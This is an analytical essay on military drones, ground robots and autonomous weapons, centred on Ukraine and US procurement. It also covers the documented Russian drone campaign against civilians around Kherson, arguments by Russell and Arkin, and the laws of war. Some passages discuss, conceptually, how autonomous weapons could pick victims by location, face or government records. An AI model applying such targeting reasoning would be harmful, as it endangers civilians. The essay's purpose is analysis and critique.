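Training operators also takes time. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 at over 30 centres, and soldiers told an interviewer cited by Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The US Army's new course for small drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, while operators of its larger drones train for at least a year. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including those in civilian work. Steckler takes Ukraine's continued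 recruiting as evidence that people still outperform the available autonomous systems. This seems plausible, since a country so short of soldiers probably wouldn't train so many pilots otherwise.

### Enough radio for everyone

A thousand drones also have to share the radio spectrum with friendly jammers, soldiers' radios and each other. In 2023 Ukrainian FPV drones mostly used two frequency bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they had spread across 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy, mainly to escape jamming. Using more frequencies makes it harder for an enemy to jam everything, but it also makes it harder for an army to keep its own signals apart. Steckler describes hundreds of systems operating at once along the front, with frequent interference and friendly fire.

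Satellite links help crews control drones beyond the reach of a ground antenna, but they can leave an army dependent on one company. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands Ukraine's Achilles drone brigade, warned in September 2026 that without a replacement for Starlink "we could lose the effectiveness of a significant number of strike crews" (quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*).

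More autonomy reduces the need for communication only if the software can run on the drone. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains that the most capable AI models need more computing power than a small drone can carry, so the drone would have to reach them through a link that an enemy can jam. A smaller model can run on board but can do less. GovAI expects armies to use both kinds of model, and judges that drones cannot yet consistently complete missions on complex battlefields without human control.

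### From Replicator to the drone office

The Biden administration began the American effort to build such a force in 2023 with the Replicator program, promising several thousand expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, the program had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly against Russian jamming.

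Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed procedure. Replicator's founders gave it no budget of its own because they thought it would move faster using money the Army, Navy and Air Force already had. But the services insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of their officers picked the drones. The Switchblade is an aircraft that is itself the munition, but one office handled the aircraft and another the munition. Steckler also notes that the programme gave units no guidance on using what they received.

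In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started a successor, the Drone Dominance Program. It has $1.1 billion and at first aimed to buy 340,000 drones. Companies compete in front of soldiers, and the Pentagon buys from those that do best. The first round, in spring 2026, tested FPV drones. The Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner won it with a fibre-optic model that scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entry.

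The Pentagon has had trouble getting Ukrainian companies to its drone competition. One firm, Stellarion, had its drones land in Detroit on the morning it was due to demonstrate them at a base three hours away, while many American competitors had had weeks to prepare (Greenberg, 2026, *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies*). In October the Pentagon postponed the round for heavy bomber drones to November, largely because about half of the 17 invited companies were Ukrainian and faced export controls and slow visas. It plans to buy up to 1,200 bomber drones in that round for $30 million, or about $25,000 each.

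The Army's separate SkyFoundry project aims to produce and buy "millions of drones within the next 2-3 years". The United States has so far delivered nowhere near that many.

On July 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced a new office to run nearly all of its drone programmes. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the office's director will answer to the deputy defence secretary, Stephen Feinberg. The office covers small drones, unmanned boats, ground robots and counter-drone weapons, as well as the AI and swarm software that guide them. The military services keep the largest and most expensive projects, including the Air Force's unmanned wingman for fighter jets and the Navy's refuelling drone.

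One office with its own authority could prevent the split that hampered the Switchblade purchase. But it couldn't supply missing batteries or train pilots, and Steckler warns that concentrating responsibility can overload the people who hold it. The Pentagon lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025, including many who knew how to buy weapons.

### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, uses the example of drones to explain why the US military adopts AI slowly. It groups the causes under eight headings.

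| Bottleneck | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object detectors that fit on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones for years after units began leaving the drones behind |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing drone, the Global Hawk |
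| Industry | American factories have no adequate substitute for Chinese parts |
| Testing | The Navy's Fire Scout, a drone helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI software update for fear of relying on it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

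Steckler served in a squadron that flew Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, and says the Army named it the top aviation battalion of 2021 partly for its commitment to pairing them. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Officers had little reason to report these problems, because the Army promoted those who made a programme look successful.

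He thinks a major war would remove most of these obstacles, as Russia's invasion did in Ukraine. Ukraine's army once took one or two years to test and approve a drone and can now do it in as little as two weeks. One soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This is sensible for a $500 drone with a pilot, but an autonomous weapon approved this way could attack the wrong people before anyone discovers the fault. The Pentagon has meanwhile cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent.

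Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that America's problem is institutional rather than technological. The best evidence for this is LUCAS, the cheap attack drone that US forces used against Iran. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have only 15 employees, but it could deliver quickly when the Pentagon removed institutional obstacles. The company got a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later.

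LUCAS shows how fast the United States can field a drone, but it is much weaker evidence of how many the country can make. Nobody outside SpektreWorks knows how far the company could expand. On mass production, Steckler's view is more convincing than Ruzic's, because new purchasing rules would not create a battery industry. Steckler doubts that even unlimited money could create one quickly once a war had begun.

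### Why ground robots lag behind aircraft

A drone flying at 50 metres clears almost every obstacle, but a ground robot has to get past every crater, ditch, fallen tree and coil of wire on its route. Autonomous driving is difficult even on good roads. Waymo's driverless cars carry large sensors and use streets the company has mapped, and they still sometimes need advice from a person in a remote office. In war, shelling can destroy a track that a robot used an hour earlier. People therefore still drive most ground robots by remote control.

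This makes the radio link essential, but hills, buildings and trees can block signals to a ground robot that a drone would receive easily. Even over flat land, the line of sight from a ten-metre mast reaches about 15 kilometres to an antenna one metre off the ground, compared with about 47 kilometres to a drone at 100 metres. Crews can send up another drone to relay the signal or fit a satellite terminal, but each adds cost and another part that can fail.

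In mud, a ground robot's wheels sink or its tracks clog, and its motors drain the battery much faster than on a road. If it gets stuck, a person may have to free it in a place where its army did not want to send anyone. Ground robots are also slow. At six kilometres an hour, a robot takes 100 minutes to cover ten kilometres, while an FPV drone flying at 20 metres a second takes just over eight. The longer trip gives enemy drones more time to find the robot.

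But ground robots can carry much heavier loads than small drones, and they can wait in one place for days using little power.

### Supply, evacuation and assault

Ukraine uses its ground robots mainly to carry things. Drones have made it so dangerous to gather near the front that soldiers spread out and dig in. They then need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials, and deliveries are harder to make (Farr 2026, *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*). If Ukraine sends a robot instead of a truck, a Russian drone can destroy the machine and its cargo but won't kill a driver.

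Ukrainian crews log ground robots' supply and evacuation missions in Delta. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) lists 7,511 of these missions in January, 11,028 in April and 25,143 in August. By early September the total for the year was about 112,000. *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (UNITED24 Media) reports that the defence ministry has since counted more than 203,000, so robots must have averaged at least 30,000 missions a month during the autumn.

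The growth is impressive, but August's missions averaged about 810 a day along a front more than 1,000 kilometres long, or less than one per kilometre. The totals also leave out how much each robot carried and how many did not return.

Evacuation may be the most valuable of these jobs. Two soldiers carrying a stretcher are slow and easy to see, and one drone can injure both of them and the casualty. A robot can bring the casualty out without stretcher-bearers, though nobody can treat the patient on the way. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Robots won’t replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* that Ukraine lacks 80 per cent of the armoured vehicles it needs for medical evacuation. The manufacturer in the article has an interest in selling both robots and armoured vehicles, but it is probably right that the robots complement the vehicles rather than replace them.

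Combat is a small part of what ground robots do. In the units that use them most, about 19 out of 20 tasks are supply or evacuation, according to Farr, who draws on Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). If the same ratio held across the army, only about 1,300 of August's 25,143 missions would have been for other purposes, including combat. On those missions, a robot may carry a machine gun, lay mines, or drive explosives up to a bunker and detonate there.

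Ukraine has contracted for 22,000 ground robots in 2026 and approved 67 models, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026). Many of the 22,000 were probably still on order, in repair or already lost in August, because if all had been in service, each would have made little more than one trip that month. Having 67 models also creates the same problem with spare parts as the variety of drones. Mukhina (2026) reported in *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* that the defence ministry began in August to buy supply and strike robots to its own specifications, with no manufacturer allowed more than half of the orders in any class.

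The United States is much further behind with ground robots than with drones. Nexithon Technologies found no established ground-robot programme in the Pentagon's weapons budget for 2027. Six companies are building prototypes of supply robots for the Army, which plans to assess them in early 2027.

### Positions taken by machines

Ukrainian units have reported a few attacks in which machines replaced assault troops, such as the one near Lyptsi in December 2024. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region without sending in infantry. By the brigade's account, drones and robots loaded with explosives attacked the fortifications, and the surviving Russians surrendered when another robot approached their damaged dugout. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines.

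The same formation later reported that one of its robots, armed with a heavy machine gun, had helped hold a position for 45 days, with breaks for maintenance and ammunition. This is arguably the more important case, because infantry spend far more time holding positions than storming them.

Both accounts come from the unit that carried out the operation, which had good reason to publicise its success but not any failed attempts. The surrender is plausible, since soldiers who have just seen one robot explode have good reason to give up when a second arrives. The attacks exposed machines to danger instead of infantry, but people still drove the machines and chose the targets. Someone also had to take custody of the prisoners, and holding the captured ground would have required either soldiers or more robots.

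### The Army of Robots

On September 26, 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, launched the Army of Robots, a network of private companies linked to a firm he is founding with backing from Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports two deadlines: a humanoid robot is to strike a Russian soldier for the first time within six months, and Ukrainian forces are to take a Russian position within twelve, using drones and robots that work together "under shared algorithms", with no infantry in the assault.

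Ground robots and humanoids would then take over the most dangerous infantry jobs, including approaching enemy positions, laying and clearing mines, reconnaissance, supply and evacuation. "Robots should fight, not people," Fedorov said. These are the goals of a former minister who is looking for investors and engineers. He has not said publicly how many soldiers the machines should replace. But he launched Ukraine's Army of Drones in 2022, when mass drone production seemed about as unlikely as these goals do now.

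The case for a humanoid robot is that people designed trenches, weapons and tools for human bodies. Fedorov's first jobs for it are reloading a machine gun, changing a battery and installing a sensor, all of which need hands. Support work still keeps soldiers near the front, for example to reload machine-gun robots that can't reload themselves. A humanoid that could do these jobs would take over some of that work.

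A humanoid is a strange choice for shooting at people, though, because a tracked robot carries a gun more steadily, is harder to knock over and does not spend power on balancing. Two-legged robots also have difficulty carrying loads through mud, and today's humanoids usually run for only a few hours on one charge. Fedorov could meet his six-month deadline with a single carefully prepared attack, which would reveal little about whether humanoids are useful in combat.

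The twelve-month goal is more significant. The 3rd Assault Brigade already claims to have taken a position without infantry in 2025, so the new element would be software that coordinates the machines. An attack in which each robot still had its own driver would only repeat that operation. Having a small crew direct a mixed group of drones and ground robots would ease the shortage of trained people as well as protect the infantry.

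### How near is a force without infantry?

Drones have already taken over much of the infantry's job of stopping an enemy's advance. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) described a Ukrainian front increasingly held by machines because the army had too few soldiers to man it. Firsov says the Russians stopped attacking in groups of 30 to 50 because there were so many drones. Fedorov says drones now carry out over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, while other estimates put the share at roughly 80 per cent.

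Taking and holding ground is much harder to hand over to machines. A drone can kill a soldier at the entrance to a cellar, but it is poor at searching the cellar, finding out whether the people inside are civilians, and staying there for a week. Soldiers also dig, make repairs, treat the wounded and free stuck vehicles, often in the same hour. Unless it had machines for all of these jobs, a force without infantry could destroy a town but not occupy it.

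Drones and ground robots need many people working behind the front line, even where no soldiers hold the trench. Steckler writes that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot. The Russian V2U appears to be an exception, but crews still have to prepare and launch it, and it flies only one mission. In Ukraine, drones and robots are moving soldiers back from the front line faster than they are reducing the number of soldiers an army needs.

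Based on evidence from Ukraine, machines can hold parts of a front for weeks with few or no infantry beside them, and can occasionally capture a small position. Replacing a brigade's infantry, some thousands of people, would take reliable ground robots that can repair and resupply one another despite mud and jamming. Ukraine's robots can't yet do that, and most still need a person to steer them around obstacles such as fallen trees.

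## What such forces could do to a civilian population

Since 2024 Russia has used small drones to drive thousands of people out of towns on the Ukrainian side of the Dnipro river, without sending soldiers across. UN investigators concluded that these attacks were crimes against humanity. People piloted most of the drones and could see their victims on a screen, so the cruelty did not depend on autonomy. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that autonomy would make such campaigns worse, mainly because attackers could kill more people by spending more money, governments could go to war more readily, and no soldier would be there to refuse an unlawful order.

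### The attacks around Kherson

Ukraine retook the southern city of Kherson in November 2022, and Russian troops withdrew to the opposite bank of the Dnipro, where the front has hardly moved since. According to *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, Russian drone crews attacked civilians across the river almost daily from July 2024. The commission, three experts working for the UN Human Rights Council, interviewed 91 people from the area and worked out where 124 videos of attacks had been filmed.

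The crews mostly used ordinary camera drones, altered to drop explosives and return for reuse. They chased people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus, and many of the victims were older people who could not run. In November 2024 a drone dropped an explosive on the car of a 40-year-old hospital employee as she arrived at work, killing her and injuring her husband. In January 2025 a 47-year-old woman walking her dog saw two drones coming and tried to hide under a bush. The explosives landed on either side of her, and she survived with a concussion and shrapnel wounds.

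Telegram channels linked to the drone units published drone footage, often with music and threats. One had more than 50,000 followers. The channels also circulated a map with about 45 square kilometres marked in red, and one post warned that "any movement is a target" inside this "red zone".

By October 2025 the commission had found the same methods along more than 300 kilometres of the river (*Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine*, 2025). Drone crews now also attacked houses, aid distribution points, generators and electrical substations. Often several drones would attack one house in turn, set it on fire and then keep neighbours and firefighters away. A woman told the commission that she no longer hung her laundry outside because it would show that people lived there. The head of an ambulance service said that one repaired ambulance lasted 12 days before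 another attack damaged it.

Local authorities counted more than 200 civilians killed and more than 2,000 injured in these attacks after July 2024. In May 2025 the commission classed the attacks as the crime against humanity of murder and the war crime of attacking civilians, and found that their primary purpose was to spread terror. It also held that publishing the videos was a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. It said then that the campaign "may amount" to the forcible transfer of a population, also a crime against humanity, and in October it concluded that it did. It inferred a coordinated policy partly because many units under one command, the "Dnepr" Group of Forces, had used the same methods for over a year.

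No court has tested these findings. Russia does not recognise the commission and left 35 written requests unanswered. The commission also examined Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones attack civilians in occupied areas, but it could not enter those areas and reached no conclusion.

Short-range drones killed 226 civilians and injured 1,528 across Ukraine in 2024, and killed 577 and injured 3,288 in 2025, according to verified counts in the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). In July 2026 they killed at least 111 and injured 710, the highest monthly toll up to then, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. The true numbers are probably higher, especially in occupied territory, where the mission has little access. In an earlier UN count, cited in Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in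 frontline areas*, 89 per cent of short-range drone casualties resulted from Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory.

The October 2026 toll was lower: 68 killed and 380 injured. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026) mentions a temporary local ceasefire near Oleshky, across the river from Kherson. While it lasted, the mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the Kherson region, but it still recorded casualties from mines. Mines stay dangerous until someone removes them, even after commanders order drone crews to stop. Nobody can recall an autonomous drone without a radio link either, but its battery soon runs out.

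### What the pilots could see

The commission calls the drones "remotely piloted" and treats their live camera feeds as evidence of intent. Most attacks took place in daylight, and in hundreds of videos the victims were visibly civilians. The pilots had correctly identified them as civilians, so better sensors or a more accurate detector would not have saved them.

Software may have steered some of the drones, such as the Molniya, for the last few seconds of flight, but a person still picked the victim. The best-documented exception in the war is the apparently pilotless drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

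A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore have had almost no effect on the Kherson campaign. But autonomy could remove the limit set by human pilots, who can each chase only one person at a time and have to be trained, housed and protected.

### Killing in proportion to money

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that weapons without operators would be weapons of mass destruction. An army whose drones each need a pilot can attack only as many people at once as it has pilots. If the drones find and attack people by themselves, a small group can launch as many as it can buy, and the number of deaths grows with the money spent. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Russell imagined a shipping container holding a million lethal quadcopters, each about the size of a tin of shoe polish.

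A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each of Russell's million weapons would have 67 cubic centimetres, less than the volume of a pack of cards. A small tin is about that size, but no army is known to have an armed autonomous drone that small. If a packed FPV drone takes up six litres, about 11,000 would fit. That is still an alarming number, though it is about a hundredth of Russell's.

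He is right that autonomy removes the need for pilots, although an army would still need factories, trucks and launch crews. He is also right that the weapons are cheap, since Ukraine buys FPV drones for around $500 each. But the argument also requires that each weapon have a good chance of killing someone, and that this chance not fall as the attack goes on. This premise is doubtful and seldom stated.

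On August 13, 2024, the governor of the Kherson region, quoted by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, reported about 3,300 drone attacks in thirty days. They killed seven people and injured 112, which is about one death for every 470 attacks. At that rate, which is only a rough guide, killing 10,000 people would take 4.7 million attacks and cost about $2.4 billion, using $500 drones that each fly once. If one drone in ten killed someone, it would take 100,000 drones and cost $50 million. Russell's conclusion depends heavily on which rate is closer to the truth.

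The Kherson rate probably understates the danger of the attack he has in mind. Some of the 3,300 attacks may have been on soldiers or empty buildings, and a surprise attack on a crowded street would kill far more people per drone. But the rate also reflects how people behave once they know about the threat. Residents listened for buzzing, ran for cover, stayed indoors or left. After the first hours of an attack, each additional drone would tend to find fewer people in the open, so deaths would rise more slowly than spending.

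Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made a related objection in 2017 to *Slaughterbots*, a short film featuring Russell about tiny killer drones. He argued that defences against small drones already existed and that governments would deploy more if such attacks became likely. Ukrainian towns have since hung nets over roads. But jamming would do little against a drone that needs no radio link or satellite signal, and people can't live under nets and behind walls for long. Shops, pharmacies and bus routes closed across the areas the commission studied, and some places lost nearly all their residents.

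A few hundred killings were enough to make thousands of people leave, so counting only deaths underestimates what these weapons can do. Small drones already come closer to Russell's description in how many people they can drive from their homes than in how many they kill.

States also have other ways to kill large numbers of civilians. In the UN mission's October 2026 figures for Ukraine, short-range drones ranked below two older kinds of weapon as a cause of civilian casualties.

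| Weapon | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and long-range drones | 177 | 1,108 |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 |
| All weapons | 372 | 1,981 |

On November 2, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had gathered to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities reported 72 deaths, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). By that count, the bombing killed more people than short-range drones killed in all of October. In March 1945, about 280 American bombers killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. The bombers carried roughly 3,000 airmen, which works out to more than 30 deaths per airman. Small numbers of attackers could therefore kill far larger numbers of people long before weapons were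 autonomous.

A state can also endanger a whole population without aiming at anyone. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power and heating systems with hundreds of drones and missiles at a time. Last winter, when temperatures fell to minus 21 degrees, millions of people went without heating or electricity for long periods. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that these attacks were also crimes against humanity in *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026). Many long-range drones fly to coordinates that people enter before launch, so they need neither a pilot nor artificial intelligence.

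Autonomy would add least to the killing power of a state that already has bombers and missiles, and more to that of a government or armed group that has money but no air force. It could also let an attacker kill chosen people and leave the buildings standing, which is hard to do with bombs. Russell also worries about this, and has given the example of killing all the males in a city between certain ages.

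### War without risk to one's own soldiers

A government that risks no soldiers may find it easier to start or continue a war. This argument depends on the assumptions that leaders hold back for fear of losses on their own side, that machines prevent most of those losses, and that nothing else restrains leaders as much.

In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could keep bombing Libya without congressional approval, despite the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without it. One of its reasons was that the operation involved no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. Most of the aircraft had pilots, so the case shows the effect of low risk rather than of drones. But a government with a force of machines could use the same argument far more often.

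Voters may also be less likely to object to a war if they expect no casualties. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested this in survey experiments with Americans. In their 2018 book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, they reported that drones had important but nuanced effects on support for military action. This finding is weaker than the claim that people will back any war fought by machines.

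Drones may also keep a crisis from growing. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which players were more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft, but retaliated less when the other side shot it down. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled air strikes shortly before they were due, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He might well have gone ahead if a crew had died. Drones could therefore lead to more small clashes but fewer that turn into wars.

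In 2016 Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann argued that the drones of the time did little to make war between states more likely, because air defences could easily shoot them down. They worried more about drones being used against groups without such defences. Cheap drones have since weakened their argument about war between states, because an army can lose hundreds of them and keep fighting.

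Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that fear of losses does not reliably prevent war. Its leaders sent well over 100,000 soldiers into Ukraine in 2022 and continued despite enormous casualties. Still, those casualties do seem to have made the war harder to sustain. The commission found that Russian authorities had trafficked men from 29 countries into their armed forces through deception and coercion, which suggests that finding enough willing Russians had become difficult or politically awkward. Machines could relieve that shortage and let a government fight for longer.

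Drones could also help a country under attack. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and its drones help it hold a front that it might otherwise lose. If a possible invader expects such a defence, cheap drones might make war less likely, so their overall effect on the number of wars is uncertain. There is better evidence that governments use force more readily against people who cannot hit back.

### The soldier who refuses

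A massacre usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Software has no conscience, and it carries out lawful and unlawful orders alike unless someone has built in a restriction. A ruler with enough machines might therefore be able to carry out killings that soldiers would resist.

Soldiers sometimes refuse to take part in attacks on civilians, and sometimes this saves lives. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between a group of villagers and the soldiers approaching them. He told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and got the villagers out. American soldiers killed several hundred other people in the village that day. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed and later imprisoned him, and the army went in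 under other commanders.

In many atrocities, obedience was far more common than refusal. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that was ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, in July 1942. The commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen out of roughly 500 accepted at once. Others dropped out later, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day. The Kherson pilots had every opportunity to recognise their victims as civilians, but the attacks went on for more than a year.

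These cases weaken the argument but do not refute it. Nazi leaders switched from shooting to gas partly because killing at close range strained the men who did it. They evidently saw the reluctance of even obedient killers as a practical problem, and technology helped them get around it.

Refusing orders seems to have more effect when many soldiers do it together. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent movements were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. This may be partly because soldiers are more likely to desert a government that is already losing. But a ruler who can't count on the army has a reason to negotiate, and a loyal robot force would weaken that reason.

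An AI-directed force would still need people to write the software, choose the targets, load the warheads and repair the drones, and any of them could refuse. But there would be fewer of them than the soldiers they replaced, so a government could more easily select them for loyalty. Most would never see a victim, and a technician who changes batteries may not know whether the drone's next target is a tank or people waiting for a bus.

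The need for soldiers' cooperation matters most in a long occupation. American counterinsurgency doctrine has used a rule of thumb of 20 security personnel for every 1,000 residents, or 20,000 for a city of a million. Soldiers in a force that large get tired, talk to residents, write home and sometimes refuse to serve again. If cameras and armed robots let an occupier manage with 5,000, it would need far fewer people to cooperate and might stay longer. Today's ground robots are far from able to do this work, and an occupier would still need officials, interrogators and informers. The attacks along the Dnipro suggest a cheaper and perhaps likelier use, in which an army makes a place unliveable from a distance without having to govern it.

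### Arkin's case for restrained machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, and because under stress they see what they expect to see. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until a suspected attacker fires. It could also record what the soldiers around it do.

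He had reason to doubt human restraint. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

Arkin proposed software he calls an "ethical governor". Before the weapon fires, the governor compares the proposed attack with rules drawn from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. It allows the attack only if the orders call for it and no rule forbids it. Arkin has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can meet this standard, and he does not claim that a robot with such a governor would be perfect.

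The governor relies on the detector's labels, so if the detector labels a farmer with a spade as a gunman, the governor will treat him as one, even if its rules are sound. This problem may shrink as detectors improve.

A harder problem for Arkin is that drone pilots already work at a distance that removes much of the fear he blames. The pilots on the left bank of the Dnipro were in no danger from a woman with a dog and had time to look, but they attacked her anyway. The commission concluded that such attacks were policy. A governor could prevent them only if the commanders who wanted the attacks installed it and left it on, and Arkin's design lets operators override it.

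Arkin's argument and the refusal argument therefore apply to different kinds of killing. Machines might reduce killings by frightened or vengeful soldiers in an army that is trying to obey the law. But if a government has decided to kill civilians, machines would remove the small protection that reluctant soldiers provide.

### Choosing victims by place, face or ethnicity

Location is the easiest trait to use for choosing targets. The rule on the Telegram channels, that anything moving in the red zone is a target, requires only a map and software that detects people and vehicles, both of which drones can already carry. It is difficult to tell a soldier from a farmer or a military truck from a bus, but an attacker willing to kill all of them doesn't need to, so high error rates in making these distinctions are not an obstacle.

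Faces are much harder to use from the air. At a distance of 50 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a strip 100 metres wide. If its images are 1,920 pixels wide, a face 15 centimetres across takes up about three pixels. Face recognition usually needs at least a few dozen, which this camera would provide only from about five metres away. A zoom lens can make up the difference, but it shows a much smaller area and needs a steadier drone. A camera directly overhead also captures mostly hair and hats, and masks, darkness and smoke make recognition harder still.

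Checkpoints offer much better conditions for face recognition, because people stop close to the camera and look towards it. Israel used it at checkpoints in Gaza, and Israeli officers told The New York Times in 2024 that it had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted members of Hamas. Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a system scans a whole city, and they may fall mainly on certain groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face-matching programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

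An attacker may not need facial recognition to target someone. Software such as Lavender can supply a name, phone records can supply an address, and the drone then only has to fly to the house. If the person on the list has moved, the drone may kill whoever lives there now.

No camera can measure ethnicity, which depends on ancestry, language, religion and how people see themselves. Software can only guess from features that are more common in one group than another, such as skin colour or dress. Some governments have tried this. The New York Times reported in 2019 that authorities in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used face recognition 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. That figure does not measure how accurate the checks were. Such guesses would be least accurate where neighbouring groups look alike and often intermarry.

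Government records usually identify members of a group more reliably than appearance does. In Rwanda in 1994, identity cards listed each holder's ethnic group, and militias at roadblocks used them to pick out Tutsis. The militias and their accomplices killed more than half a million people in about 100 days, largely with machetes and guns. A state that holds such records could load addresses into drones as easily as it could print them for a militia. The records would miss people who had fled or had false papers, and include some who no longer considered themselves part of the group. In Rwanda such errors did little to slow the killing. Militias also killed people who had no card, or whose card listed them as Hutu, because they looked like Tutsis.

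## The laws of war and the treaty talks

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, already forbids attacks like those around Kherson, whatever weapon an army uses. It also limits how commanders may use autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with these weapons specifically. Commanders still have to apply general rules from the 1970s to drones that pick their own targets. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of experts until 2028 to draft an "instrument" and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

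### Three tests for one drone

Suppose a commander sends a drone without a radio link to a two-kilometre-wide square of farmland around a crossroads. For the next hour, its software will direct it to attack any vehicle it finds there. Whether this is lawful depends mainly on the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules as binding customary law.

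Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or their property. The order to attack any vehicle breaks this rule unless the commander has good reason to believe that only military vehicles are in the square. Without such a reason, the attack is unlawful from launch, even if the drone happens to hit a tank. Restricting the drone to one model of tank would probably solve the problem, because a tank in enemy hands is a military objective wherever it is. A lorry is one only if the enemy is using it for military purposes or intends to, and the drone's camera may not show that.

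People are even harder to classify, since a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is protected. An attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers this rule. A developer who sets a detector's confidence threshold at 80 per cent is therefore helping to make a legal decision, perhaps without realising it.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If a drone finds a fuel lorry beside a bus stop, its software may be able to count the people waiting. It will have much more trouble judging the lorry's military value, which could be high if the fuel is for tanks about to attack but almost nothing if the tanks have already withdrawn. A commander could avoid the problem by forbidding any attack when someone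 is within, say, 50 metres of the target. This rule is cruder than the proportionality test and would rule out some lawful attacks, but software could apply it.

The commander must also consider the whole plan. If an army sends out 100 such drones and expects two to hit civilian cars carrying three people each, the commander should expect about six civilian deaths. It is debatable whether mistaken identity belongs in the proportionality test, which is mainly about bystanders, but a commander who knows the error rate can't treat those deaths as unforeseen.

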